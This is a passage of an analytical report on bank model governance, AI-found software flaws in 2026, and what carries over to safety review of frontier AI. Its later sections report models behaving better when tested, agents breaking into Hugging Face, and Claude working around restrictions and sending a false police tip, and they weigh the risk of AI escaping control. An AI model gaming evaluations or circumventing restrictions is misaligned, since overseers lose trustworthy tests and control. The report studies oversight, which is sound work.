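Uptake may be low because good plans are hard to write, or because many manufacturers rarely update their software. The second reason wouldn't apply to a bank that retrains its models every month. A US bank can also write such a plan into its own policy without a regulator's approval. For ordinary retraining on the same inputs, a plan like this is probably the easiest way to cut delay.

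### Rules and delays as a stopgap

While the new model is under review, the bank can protect customers with simple fixed rules, which are cruder but fall outside the US model guidance, so a fraud team can add one the same day. A rule against account takeovers might hold any transfer above $1,000 to a new payee in the first 24 hours after a password reset. Staff can test the rule on last month's payments in an afternoon and count the honest customers it would have stopped. Each rule should have an end date, or the bank will accumulate hundreds of rules whose purpose nobody remembers.

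Jagtiani and colleagues propose slowing down risky payments. Their system marks a payment yellow or red if its size, its recipient or the number of recent payments is unusual. Staff then call the person who requested it, on a number already on file, before releasing the money. A criminal who imitates an executive on a video call can't answer the real executive's phone. Under the proposal, every payment above $500,000 would require such a call.

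The article estimates the added time at about three minutes for a suspicious payment. Some legitimate high-value payments that used to clear in a few minutes could take 15 to 20 minutes. It also estimates that fraud operations will cost 10% to 15% more in the first six to 12 months after a bank introduces real-time AI checks, partly because of extra false positives and partly because the bank runs two systems at once. These estimates are rough, and the article offers little evidence for them.

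At the hypothetical bank, a three-minute call about each of the 2,150 extra payments the new model flags each day would take about 108 hours of staff time, a fifth of the time full investigations would take. Calling also makes the model's mistakes much less harmful, because an honest customer gets a phone call instead of a declined payment. A bank could therefore let a partly reviewed model delay payments well before it lets the model refuse them.

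Delays work for transfers but not for most card purchases, because shoppers won't wait three minutes at a supermarket till. Calling the customer is much better at stopping account takeovers than scams. The real owner of a hijacked account will say that the payment isn't theirs, but someone who believes a scammer's story may insist on sending the money.

The article argues that delaying payments works, and cites British figures for scams in which victims make the payment themselves. The number of cases fell by 20% in 2024, after banks had invested in detecting and interrupting such payments. But losses fell by only 2%, so the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. If the interventions caused the fall in cases, they seem to have stopped mainly small scams. The fall may have had other causes, and the figures don't separate the effect of delays from that of better detection.

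### Stopping a model that goes wrong

All these methods assume that the bank can see a problem and stop the model. Some people in the industry would rely on that ability much more. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, argues that validation before use is "nearly impossible" for tools that adapt after release, that suppliers update continuously, or that staff apply to new problems. It adds that a bank that can't deploy defensive AI because its validation process was designed for accounting models ends up facing more risk with fewer tools.

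The argument is convincing for a general-purpose AI model that its supplier may change next week, but weaker for fraud scores, which the article puts in the same group. Most of these change only when the bank retrains them, so developers can test each version first. Amekoe and colleagues also found no gain from continuous learning. Even for a tool that changes by itself, a test on the first day can catch gross faults, which caused most of the damage in the rushed systems described earlier.

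The obvious reply is that monitoring only helps a bank that can act on what it sees. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, seemed to show that most can't. The figure comes from the Wolters Kluwer survey, which doesn't support the headline. In April 2026, the survey asked 230 individual banking professionals, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" They had four answers to choose from:

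| Least prepared area | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.8% |
| Kill-switch protocols | 34.4% |
| Compensating customers | 15.7% |
| Adversarial attacks | 12.2% |

The 72% is the sum of the top two answers. Each respondent had to name exactly one weakest area, whether their bank had excellent controls or none. About 79 people chose kill switches, and the survey counted people, not banks. The second-largest group by job title was heads of regulatory reporting, who may be especially aware of problems in that area. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, used the answer to claim in its press release that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", but respondents were never asked whether they were.

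Other surveys suggest that the worry is still reasonable. Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk* cites a 2026 poll of more than 600 IT and business professionals in Europe by the professional association ISACA. In that poll, 59% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. The poll covered many industries, and some respondents may not have had jobs where they would know. Grant Thornton surveyed 950 executives in 2026 and found that those at banks were more likely than those in any other industry to call their AI controls untested. None of these surveys shows how many banks could quickly switch off a faulty fraud model.

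Switching off a model that behaves abnormally may be the wrong response. Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, warns in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that taking fraud screening offline without a fallback is itself an incident. He recommends graduated controls: slow the system down, narrow what it may do, require a human decision, and only then stop it completely. He also thinks most institutions haven't defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would know when to use the switch. The limits a bank sets for its live trial can provide that definition once the model is in full use.

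Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. Duffus and May (2026), who work for Wolters Kluwer, argue that a stop control depends on a named person and on supplier contracts that give the bank the right to use it. A stop function in the software is not enough if the duty manager needs a committee's permission to use it at three in the morning.

For fraud models, the bank can get a fallback cheaply by reversing the shadow run. After the new model takes over, the old one keeps scoring every payment without affecting decisions. If the new model fails, the old one is already receiving live data and can take over within minutes. The bank should rehearse the switch during a quiet hour, since an untested fallback may not work. Thieves will learn to evade the old model, so it will be a poor defence after a year or two, but it would still protect customers better than no model while the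 developers find the fault.

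## Did bank oversight slow the response to AI-found software flaws in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. Attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws, so banks had an unknown and possibly short time to repair their systems. They couldn't set their own pace, as they can when moving a fraud model from shadow mode to full use.

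Four things could have slowed a bank's response. The bank might have lacked access to the model, or internal approval to use it. The flawed software's maintainers might not have fixed it. Or the bank might have been unable to install the fixes quickly without breaking something. Model governance mainly affects approval. Installing a fix falls under change control, a separate process for testing and scheduling changes to a bank's live systems.

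### What the authorities told banks

Bowman said in an April speech that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called the largest banks together that month to discuss Mythos. Banks of all sizes had told regulators they were worried about getting access to it. By then the US agencies had excluded generative AI from their model risk guidance, ten days after Glasswing began. The old guidance could therefore have delayed a US bank's use of Mythos by ten days at most, unless the bank's own policy kept the old requirements.

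The main European document is a letter of 7 July from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked the banks' chief executives for an action plan by 31 October. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, reports that the letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

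Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wanted banks to patch faster, strengthen their monitoring and AI-enabled defences, and check that their suppliers could keep up. An annex suggests using AI tools to look for flaws, but only after "a thorough assessment" of their benefits and risks. It also recommends AI defences more generally, with "appropriate governance, validation and human oversight".

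The letter doesn't specify how long a thorough assessment should take or who should do it. A bank could spend two days testing a scanner on a copy of one system, or six months taking it through every committee. A cautious European bank could read "thorough" as strictly as US banks read the old request for an annual review. The annex lists these actions for banks to consider, which leaves some room for a short assessment, but a supervisor reviewing the plan may well ask about each one.

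The ECB's wording has one advantage over the framework the OCC gave US examiners in November. The assessment has to cover a tool's benefits, so a bank can weigh the flaws it would leave undiscovered while it waits against the danger that the tool exposes its source code. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets across the EU, warn that a capable AI model can search leaked code for weaknesses. A bank that sends its code to an outside company therefore needs to know who can read it and how long the company keeps it. Finding this out should take days if the company cooperates.

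Buch also postponed the ECB's annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the urgent work. The ECB offered to consider changes to inspections and to less relevant corrective work case by case. With these steps, it acknowledged fairly clearly that supervision and defence compete for the same staff. However, banks had to write an action plan that autumn instead, so the relief may have been small. The questionnaire covers IT risk as a whole, so its postponement does not show whether model validation slowed the response.

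The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a joint statement of 31 July, describes an imbalance in which attackers can benefit from new models while defenders have to respond through "quality assured protocols". The ESAs give more practical detail than the ECB on installing fixes quickly. They suggest automated patching for high-risk systems, with clear rules on which patches qualify, automated tests, a release schedule and a way to reverse a bad patch. Their annex adds no new requirements.

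The ESAs encourage firms to extend automated patching to backup and disaster recovery systems, but this needs care. If a faulty patch reaches the main and backup systems together, as could have happened with CrowdStrike's update, the bank loses its fallback. Patching the backup a day or two later would reduce that risk but leave the backup vulnerable for slightly longer.

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in May, about two months before the ECB's letter, and industry guidance for UK firms followed in June. Buch lists both among the international guidelines for euro-area banks, so the ECB evidently saw no conflict with its own advice.

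Neither the ECB nor the ESAs told banks to get a supervisor's permission before using an AI scanner or installing a patch. The ECB expected banks to act at once, without waiting for it to review their plans. If European oversight slowed banks down, it was probably through how they interpreted phrases like "thorough assessment" and the time their staff spent answering supervisors.

### Access to Mythos and approval to use it

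Anthropic decided who could use Mythos. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The only bank among them is JPMorganChase, which is not a euro-area bank. The project probably included other banks, because Anthropic's May progress report refers to "one of our Glasswing partner banks".

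Access seems to have become easier over the year. Anthropic gave Mythos to 150 more organisations after the launch (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In October it merged Glasswing with a second programme for security researchers, creating three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI had started a similar effort, Project Daybreak, in June. A bank without Mythos could therefore look for another tool, though perhaps a weaker one.

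Lack of access to Mythos also mattered less for widely used software. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in such a program and the program's maintainers fix it, every bank that runs the program can install the fix. A bank without Mythos gets no such help with software it wrote itself.

The evidence on approval is thinner. Anthropic's May report describes a criminal who took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a $1.5 million wire transfer. Mythos helped the partner bank detect and stop the transfer. The report came out about six weeks after Glasswing's launch, so at least one bank had approved the model for some real work by then. This is a single story from the company that sells the model, and the bank may have started its checks before the launch, but it shows that approval didn't have to take nine months.

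The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers in November, reports that 85% of the banks the ECB supervises use generative AI, so most of them have some way of approving it. The figure doesn't show how long approval takes, and a tool that summarises documents is much easier to approve than one that reads the code of a payment system.

Approval of a tool like Mythos can also stall in legal, purchasing or security checks, even if the bank's model validators never see it.

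### Who was fixing the flaws?

Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard and tracks individual flaws in a ledger. Together, the dashboard and ledger are the best public record of how AI-found flaws move from discovery to repair.

In November, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Poireault describes these as validated flaws, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and some may be false alarms.

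Anthropic's dashboard gives a much higher number of fixes, 629. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the numbers differ because the dashboard counts every fix maintainers have released, even if they never replied to Anthropic's report, while VulnCheck used the status in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement. The dashboard's figure is probably closer to the truth, and it can be compared over time.

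| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | About 23,000 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Fixes released | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The May counts of reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and most of the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

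From early September to 2 November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 13 new reports for each new fix they released. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even worse figure, with only 15 more flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger over those two months. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so it is a poor guide to how quickly flaws are fixed.

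By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, according to the dashboard. This figure understates their speed because more than half of the reports had arrived in the previous two months. Of the roughly 2,300 flaws reported by early September, maintainers had fixed at least 18% by then and no more than 27% by November. Maintainers did have a backlog, but the trend doesn't support VulnCheck's description of the project as "a staggering failure".

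Much of the delay came before maintainers saw a flaw. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They confirmed 6,009 (94%), but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls human validation the company's bottleneck.

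Sending reports unchecked moves the bottleneck to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. One project isn't enough to estimate a general error rate, but even a false report takes a maintainer's time. Cornelißen writes that in October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

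Maintainers also can't rely on the AI's own severity ratings to decide what to fix first. In September, Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

More checking before a report goes out may therefore speed up repairs. Cornelißen runs an AI scanning project that verifies each flaw before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He is describing his own project, which is small enough to make careful checking easy. But his account fits what happened at curl, where Anthropic saved time by skipping the check and the maintainers lost more.

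Large software companies seem to have moved faster. According to Anthropic's May report, a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The ledger leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners make to their own products, so it understates the project's total effect. Large companies can pay engineers to do the work, which many open-source projects can't.

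None of these counts measures how fast banks responded. The ledger covers open-source software, doesn't record which flaws affect banks, and excludes flaws that banks find in their own code. A bank may also not yet have installed a fix that the ledger lists.

### Installing the fixes

The published flaws include some in the Linux operating system, the PostgreSQL database and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. A large bank almost certainly runs all three somewhere. Others are in ClamAV and Suricata, tools that look for malicious files and network intruders, so a bank that uses them also needs to patch its defences.

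When maintainers release a fix, the bank has to find every system that uses the faulty version, including those its suppliers run. It then tests the fix, chooses a time when a failure would do little damage, and prepares a way to undo the change. In Verizon's study, which covered many industries, the median time was 43 days. Buch concentrates on this stage in her letter, asking banks to check whether they have enough staff and capacity for changes, prepare for more frequent patching, and require faster repairs in supplier contracts.

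Many euro-area banks were poorly prepared to respond to AI-found flaws. According to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026), the ECB's latest supervisory review found weaknesses in cybersecurity or IT at 92% of banks and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The 92% figure doesn't separate minor weaknesses from serious ones. In her letter, Buch tells banks to deal with weaknesses that inspectors and a 2024 stress test had already found, so at least some of them predate Mythos, and slow approval of a new AI tool can't explain those.

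HSBC, a large British bank, put nonmandatory system changes on hold until the end of 2026 and moved all available technology staff to cyberdefence, EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push*. Its chief information officer said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Pausing other changes frees engineers and leaves more safe times to install updates, but it does little to speed up a committee's approval of an AI scanner. The decision is therefore modest evidence that HSBC was held back more by limited staff and installation time than by the approval process.

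AI could help write the fixes, though a bank would still have to test them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked the AI models ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no unintended changes. Few patches passed. The models often blocked only some of the exploits, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers chose difficult cases, and newer models may do better. For now, a bank that released such patches automatically would risk outages and might still be open to attack.

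To compare approval with installation, suppose a bank wants to run an AI scanner on its own software. Its engineers can fix 30 of the flaws found each week, but the team that manages changes can safely install only 20 fixes.

| | Fixes installed in the first year |
|---|---:|
| 12-week approval, 20 fixes a week | 800 |
| 6-week approval, 20 fixes a week | 920 |
| 12-week approval, 30 fixes a week | 1,200 |

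Halving the approval time adds 15%, while raising installation capacity by half adds 50%. But the totals count all flaws equally. If the scanner finds the most dangerous flaws in its first few days, a six-week delay could matter more than several hundred minor fixes. A bank could get most of the benefit of an earlier start by giving the scanner early, read-only access to its most exposed systems while the rest of the assessment continues.

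The same reasoning applies to patches from outside. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. That count excludes unpublished flaws, and attackers may use more of the 442 later. But a bank that installed the fixes for those two within days could safely have taken longer to install most of the others.

### Was model governance the main constraint?

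Bank oversight almost certainly didn't slow the response to flaws in open-source and suppliers' software. A bank doesn't need to approve Mythos, or any other AI tool, to install a patch that someone else has written. The publicly documented delays came from checking the AI's findings, reporting them and fixing the flaws, all of which happened outside banks. Once a patch was available, a bank's ability to install it safely probably mattered most, though the evidence for this is indirect.

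Change control, a different kind of oversight, may have slowed installation. It also requires tests and approvals, and an overcautious bank can apply them to an urgent patch as slowly as to a new mobile app. Loosening model validation wouldn't help with that, but agreeing in advance which patches can be installed automatically, as the ESAs suggest, would help if the bank still tests the patches and can reverse them.

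The banks' action plans could provide better evidence. On 9 November the ECB was assessing them and intended to share good practices with the industry. In her letter, Buch asked banks for measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines, but not how long they had taken to approve an AI tool or what they had found in the meantime. Unless supervisors ask about this in follow-up meetings, the plans may show what banks intend to do but not what delayed them.

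Model governance is more likely to have seriously slowed the search for flaws in a bank's own code. No outside maintainer would fix those flaws, and without an approved scanner the bank might not find them before an attacker did. Approval would be the main cause of delay at a bank that had access to a capable model, a lot of its own software to search, and engineers free to fix the flaws it found. HSBC's pause suggests that even a very large bank had few engineers to spare.

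## What carries over to safety review of frontier AI?

Anthropic had to decide whether to release Mythos, and to whom, before any bank could decide whether to use it. AI laboratories review frontier models before release, much as a bank validates a fraud model. But only the bank uses its fraud model, while a general-purpose model that helps a bank's engineers find software flaws can also help a thief find them.

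### What laboratories and governments test

The laboratory's own staff check whether a new model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and how easily people can get around its safeguards. Outside groups repeat or extend some of this work. According to OpenAI, outside groups tested how well GPT-5 could hack, plan laboratory biology and work alone for long periods, and whether it tried to deceive its overseers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment in which the group, which studies deceptive AI, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol) with earlier models and with versions saved before release.

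Governments test some models too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported working with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, and said that its outside testers received early and final versions of its o3 model. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK one is the AI Security Institute. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK business, calls the company's work with the UK institute a partnership, which suggests that laboratories work with it by agreement.

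The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and manage serious risks, but developers can release them without prior approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers, The Next Web reported that month.

Public evidence on how long the tests take is about as poor as it is for banks. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, complained that it had less time to test o3 than an earlier OpenAI model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR also said that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough by itself.

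There is some evidence that tests have delayed releases, but it is thin. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he doesn't name them or say how long the delays lasted or what legal power officials used. If he is right, the US has something like a licensing system with rules that developers' customers can't see.

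Laboratories have also slowed their own work. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing a stage of training to improve safety after their AI agents misbehaved in 2026. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first, which delayed access for everyone else.

### How a frontier model differs from a fraud model

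The table compares the two kinds of review. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

| | Bank's fraud model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Bank staff who didn't build it | Laboratory staff, invited evaluators, government testers |
| Power to block | A senior approver or committee | The laboratory's executives and, by VandeHei's account, US officials |
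| Evidence of failure | Confirmed thefts, some weeks late | Test results, with few real cases of the worst harms |
| Reversal | The old model can take over within minutes | A laboratory can close access to a model it hosts, but can't recall released weights |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the bank and its customers | Possibly people who have never used the model |

Bank regulators expect reviewers to be independent of the developers and to have the authority to force changes. Outside evaluators of frontier AI are more independent than a bank's validators, but they lack that authority. A laboratory can also stop inviting them, while a bank that dismissed its validators would have to justify that to an examiner.

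The last row of the table is the best argument for putting laboratories under more outside control than fraud teams. A laboratory earns money when it releases a model, but misuse of the model may harm people with no connection to the laboratory. In that respect, a frontier model is more like a bank's anti-money-laundering model than its fraud model.

Delay also affects frontier AI differently. Each day that the hypothetical bank's fraud model is delayed, thieves take money that the model would have saved. Delaying a frontier model by a day can reduce total harm if attackers would have gained more from it than defenders. Nobody can measure that balance well before release, and it may differ between hacking, biology and fraud.

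Tests of frontier models are also less reliable, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. A fraud model gives the same payment the same score during validation as it does in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem as one of three objections to testing only the finished model. Running the same tests for longer wouldn't solve it.

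Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI systems, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control, and a laboratory may have trained its model to do well on the tests that exist. Bank validators have a milder form of this problem with models that detect money laundering.

### Giving defenders a model first

A laboratory can let defenders use a capable model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Glasswing and OpenAI with Project Daybreak. If a bank finds and fixes a flaw first, an attacker who later gets an equally good model can't exploit that flaw. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI make the same case for testing unreleased models against encryption, because finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act" (Anthropic, 2026).

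Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model, whatever the laboratory does with its own. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The estimate is for general performance, and the gap in hacking ability could be wider or narrower. But it suggests that defenders may have only three to six months, or less if someone steals a leading model.

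Three months is enough for some repairs. At the median patching time of 43 days in Verizon's study, a bank that receives a finished patch in the first month should have it installed by the third. Flaws in open-source software take longer because someone has to write the patch first. Most of those that Anthropic had reported by early September were still unfixed two months later. Writing and installing the fix for a typical flaw in that group would take more than three months.

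A bank's capacity to install fixes also limits how much it gains from a head start. Suppose the hypothetical bank can install 20 fixes a week, and an AI scanner finds 1,000 flaws in its software on the first day. The bank would fix 260 of them in three months and 520 in six. With twice the capacity, it could fix 520 in three months. Hiring enough engineers to double its capacity would therefore help this bank as much as doubling its head start, and it can hire them without anyone's permission.

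Some defences take much longer to put in place. To replace a weak encryption method, a company has to find every system that uses it, including its suppliers' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before the public did, plan to finish moving their own systems to newer methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A large bank with decades-old software would probably need longer.

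A head start of a few weeks helps defenders who already know which of their systems are most exposed and can patch them quickly. Most defenders would need at least six months. But if rivals catch up within six months, keeping the model restricted after that mainly hurts defenders who don't have access.

Unequal access is the most obvious objection to these programmes, and banks worried about it with Mythos. Once organisations with access have fixed their systems, attackers may turn to those without it. The laboratory chooses who gets access, and it has a commercial reason to favour large customers.

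Wider access increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of letting an outsider use the model, and that these leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in three months is then about 3% with ten organisations and 36% with 150. The rate is invented, but Anthropic faced this trade-off when it gave Mythos to 150 more organisations after the launch. A laboratory can cancel a stolen login within hours, so these leaks would do far less damage than the theft of the weights.

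Expert evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for paid access to public AI models and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near misses.

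The other main objection is that many defenders can't fix the flaws they find. When repairs fall behind, as they did with Glasswing, giving the model to more defenders lengthens the list of known flaws without making anyone safer, and the list would help attackers if it leaked. A laboratory could respond by expanding access only as fast as flaws are repaired, or by paying for the repairs.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

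Tests on a finished model come too late to prevent some failures. According to Apollo Research, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did this much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have prevented the break-in. Apollo also points out that a dangerous model could do harm while only the laboratory's own staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

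In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's while the company develops its models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of three arrangements are fairly clear.

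| | Access | Publication | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | Public reports, including on Apollo's working conditions | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't on an approved list |
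| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce edits its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions | No publication of results on models that only OpenAI uses |

The details on METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo's terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

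Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about internal-only models, which looks like the most serious limit because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management will see them.

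Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the scheme falls short of the promise.

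METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI to do the research. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said this information could help other developers move faster.

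A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White refused to supply the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Her reply was candid, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement.

METR did use its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so the timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind. Still, METR questioned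 a risk rating in public, which would be very unusual for a bank validator.

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both work on site and see internal documents. Bank examiners can also demand records, and their agency can order changes, while METR can't make Anthropic do anything. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners normally keep theirs secret.

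Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, Gyges argues, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR itself discloses the social ties, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, and the right to publish without a veto partly answers the criticism, because Anthropic would attract attention if it ended the arrangement after a bad report. The point about authority still holds. (Legal authority is no guarantee either, as TD Bank twice stopped a monitoring project that the OCC had asked for.)

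Funding is another weakness. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). With that much at stake, Accenture has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

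### When the test itself does harm

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the company wrote, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

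Anthropic called the impact minimal, and nothing suggests that the false tip misled an investigation. But the case contradicts the assumption behind most advice on model review that testing is safe and the danger comes with release. A bank can run a fraud model in shadow mode for months without affecting customers. An AI agent with live internet access, however, can affect people outside the test as soon as the test begins, so a longer test gives it more opportunities to do harm.

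Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. This protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less realistic and may make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested. In the long term, it might be better to give agents copies of real websites, allow live connections only to sites whose owners have agreed, and have software stop the run when an agent tries to go anywhere else. Someone should also read the logs within a day, because two months is far too long for a company that cites monitoring as part of its safety case.

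Outside testing carries the same danger, since the evaluator may control the computers that run the model. After the Claude incidents, Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity tests with new security requirements for evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Such requirements take time to meet, so they probably favour large evaluators over small ones. METR says an initial scan found no evidence of AI agents hacking anyone during its own evaluations.

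### The dispute over cryptography research

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that the companies told the US government, which asked laboratories to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, the two companies issued their joint statement.

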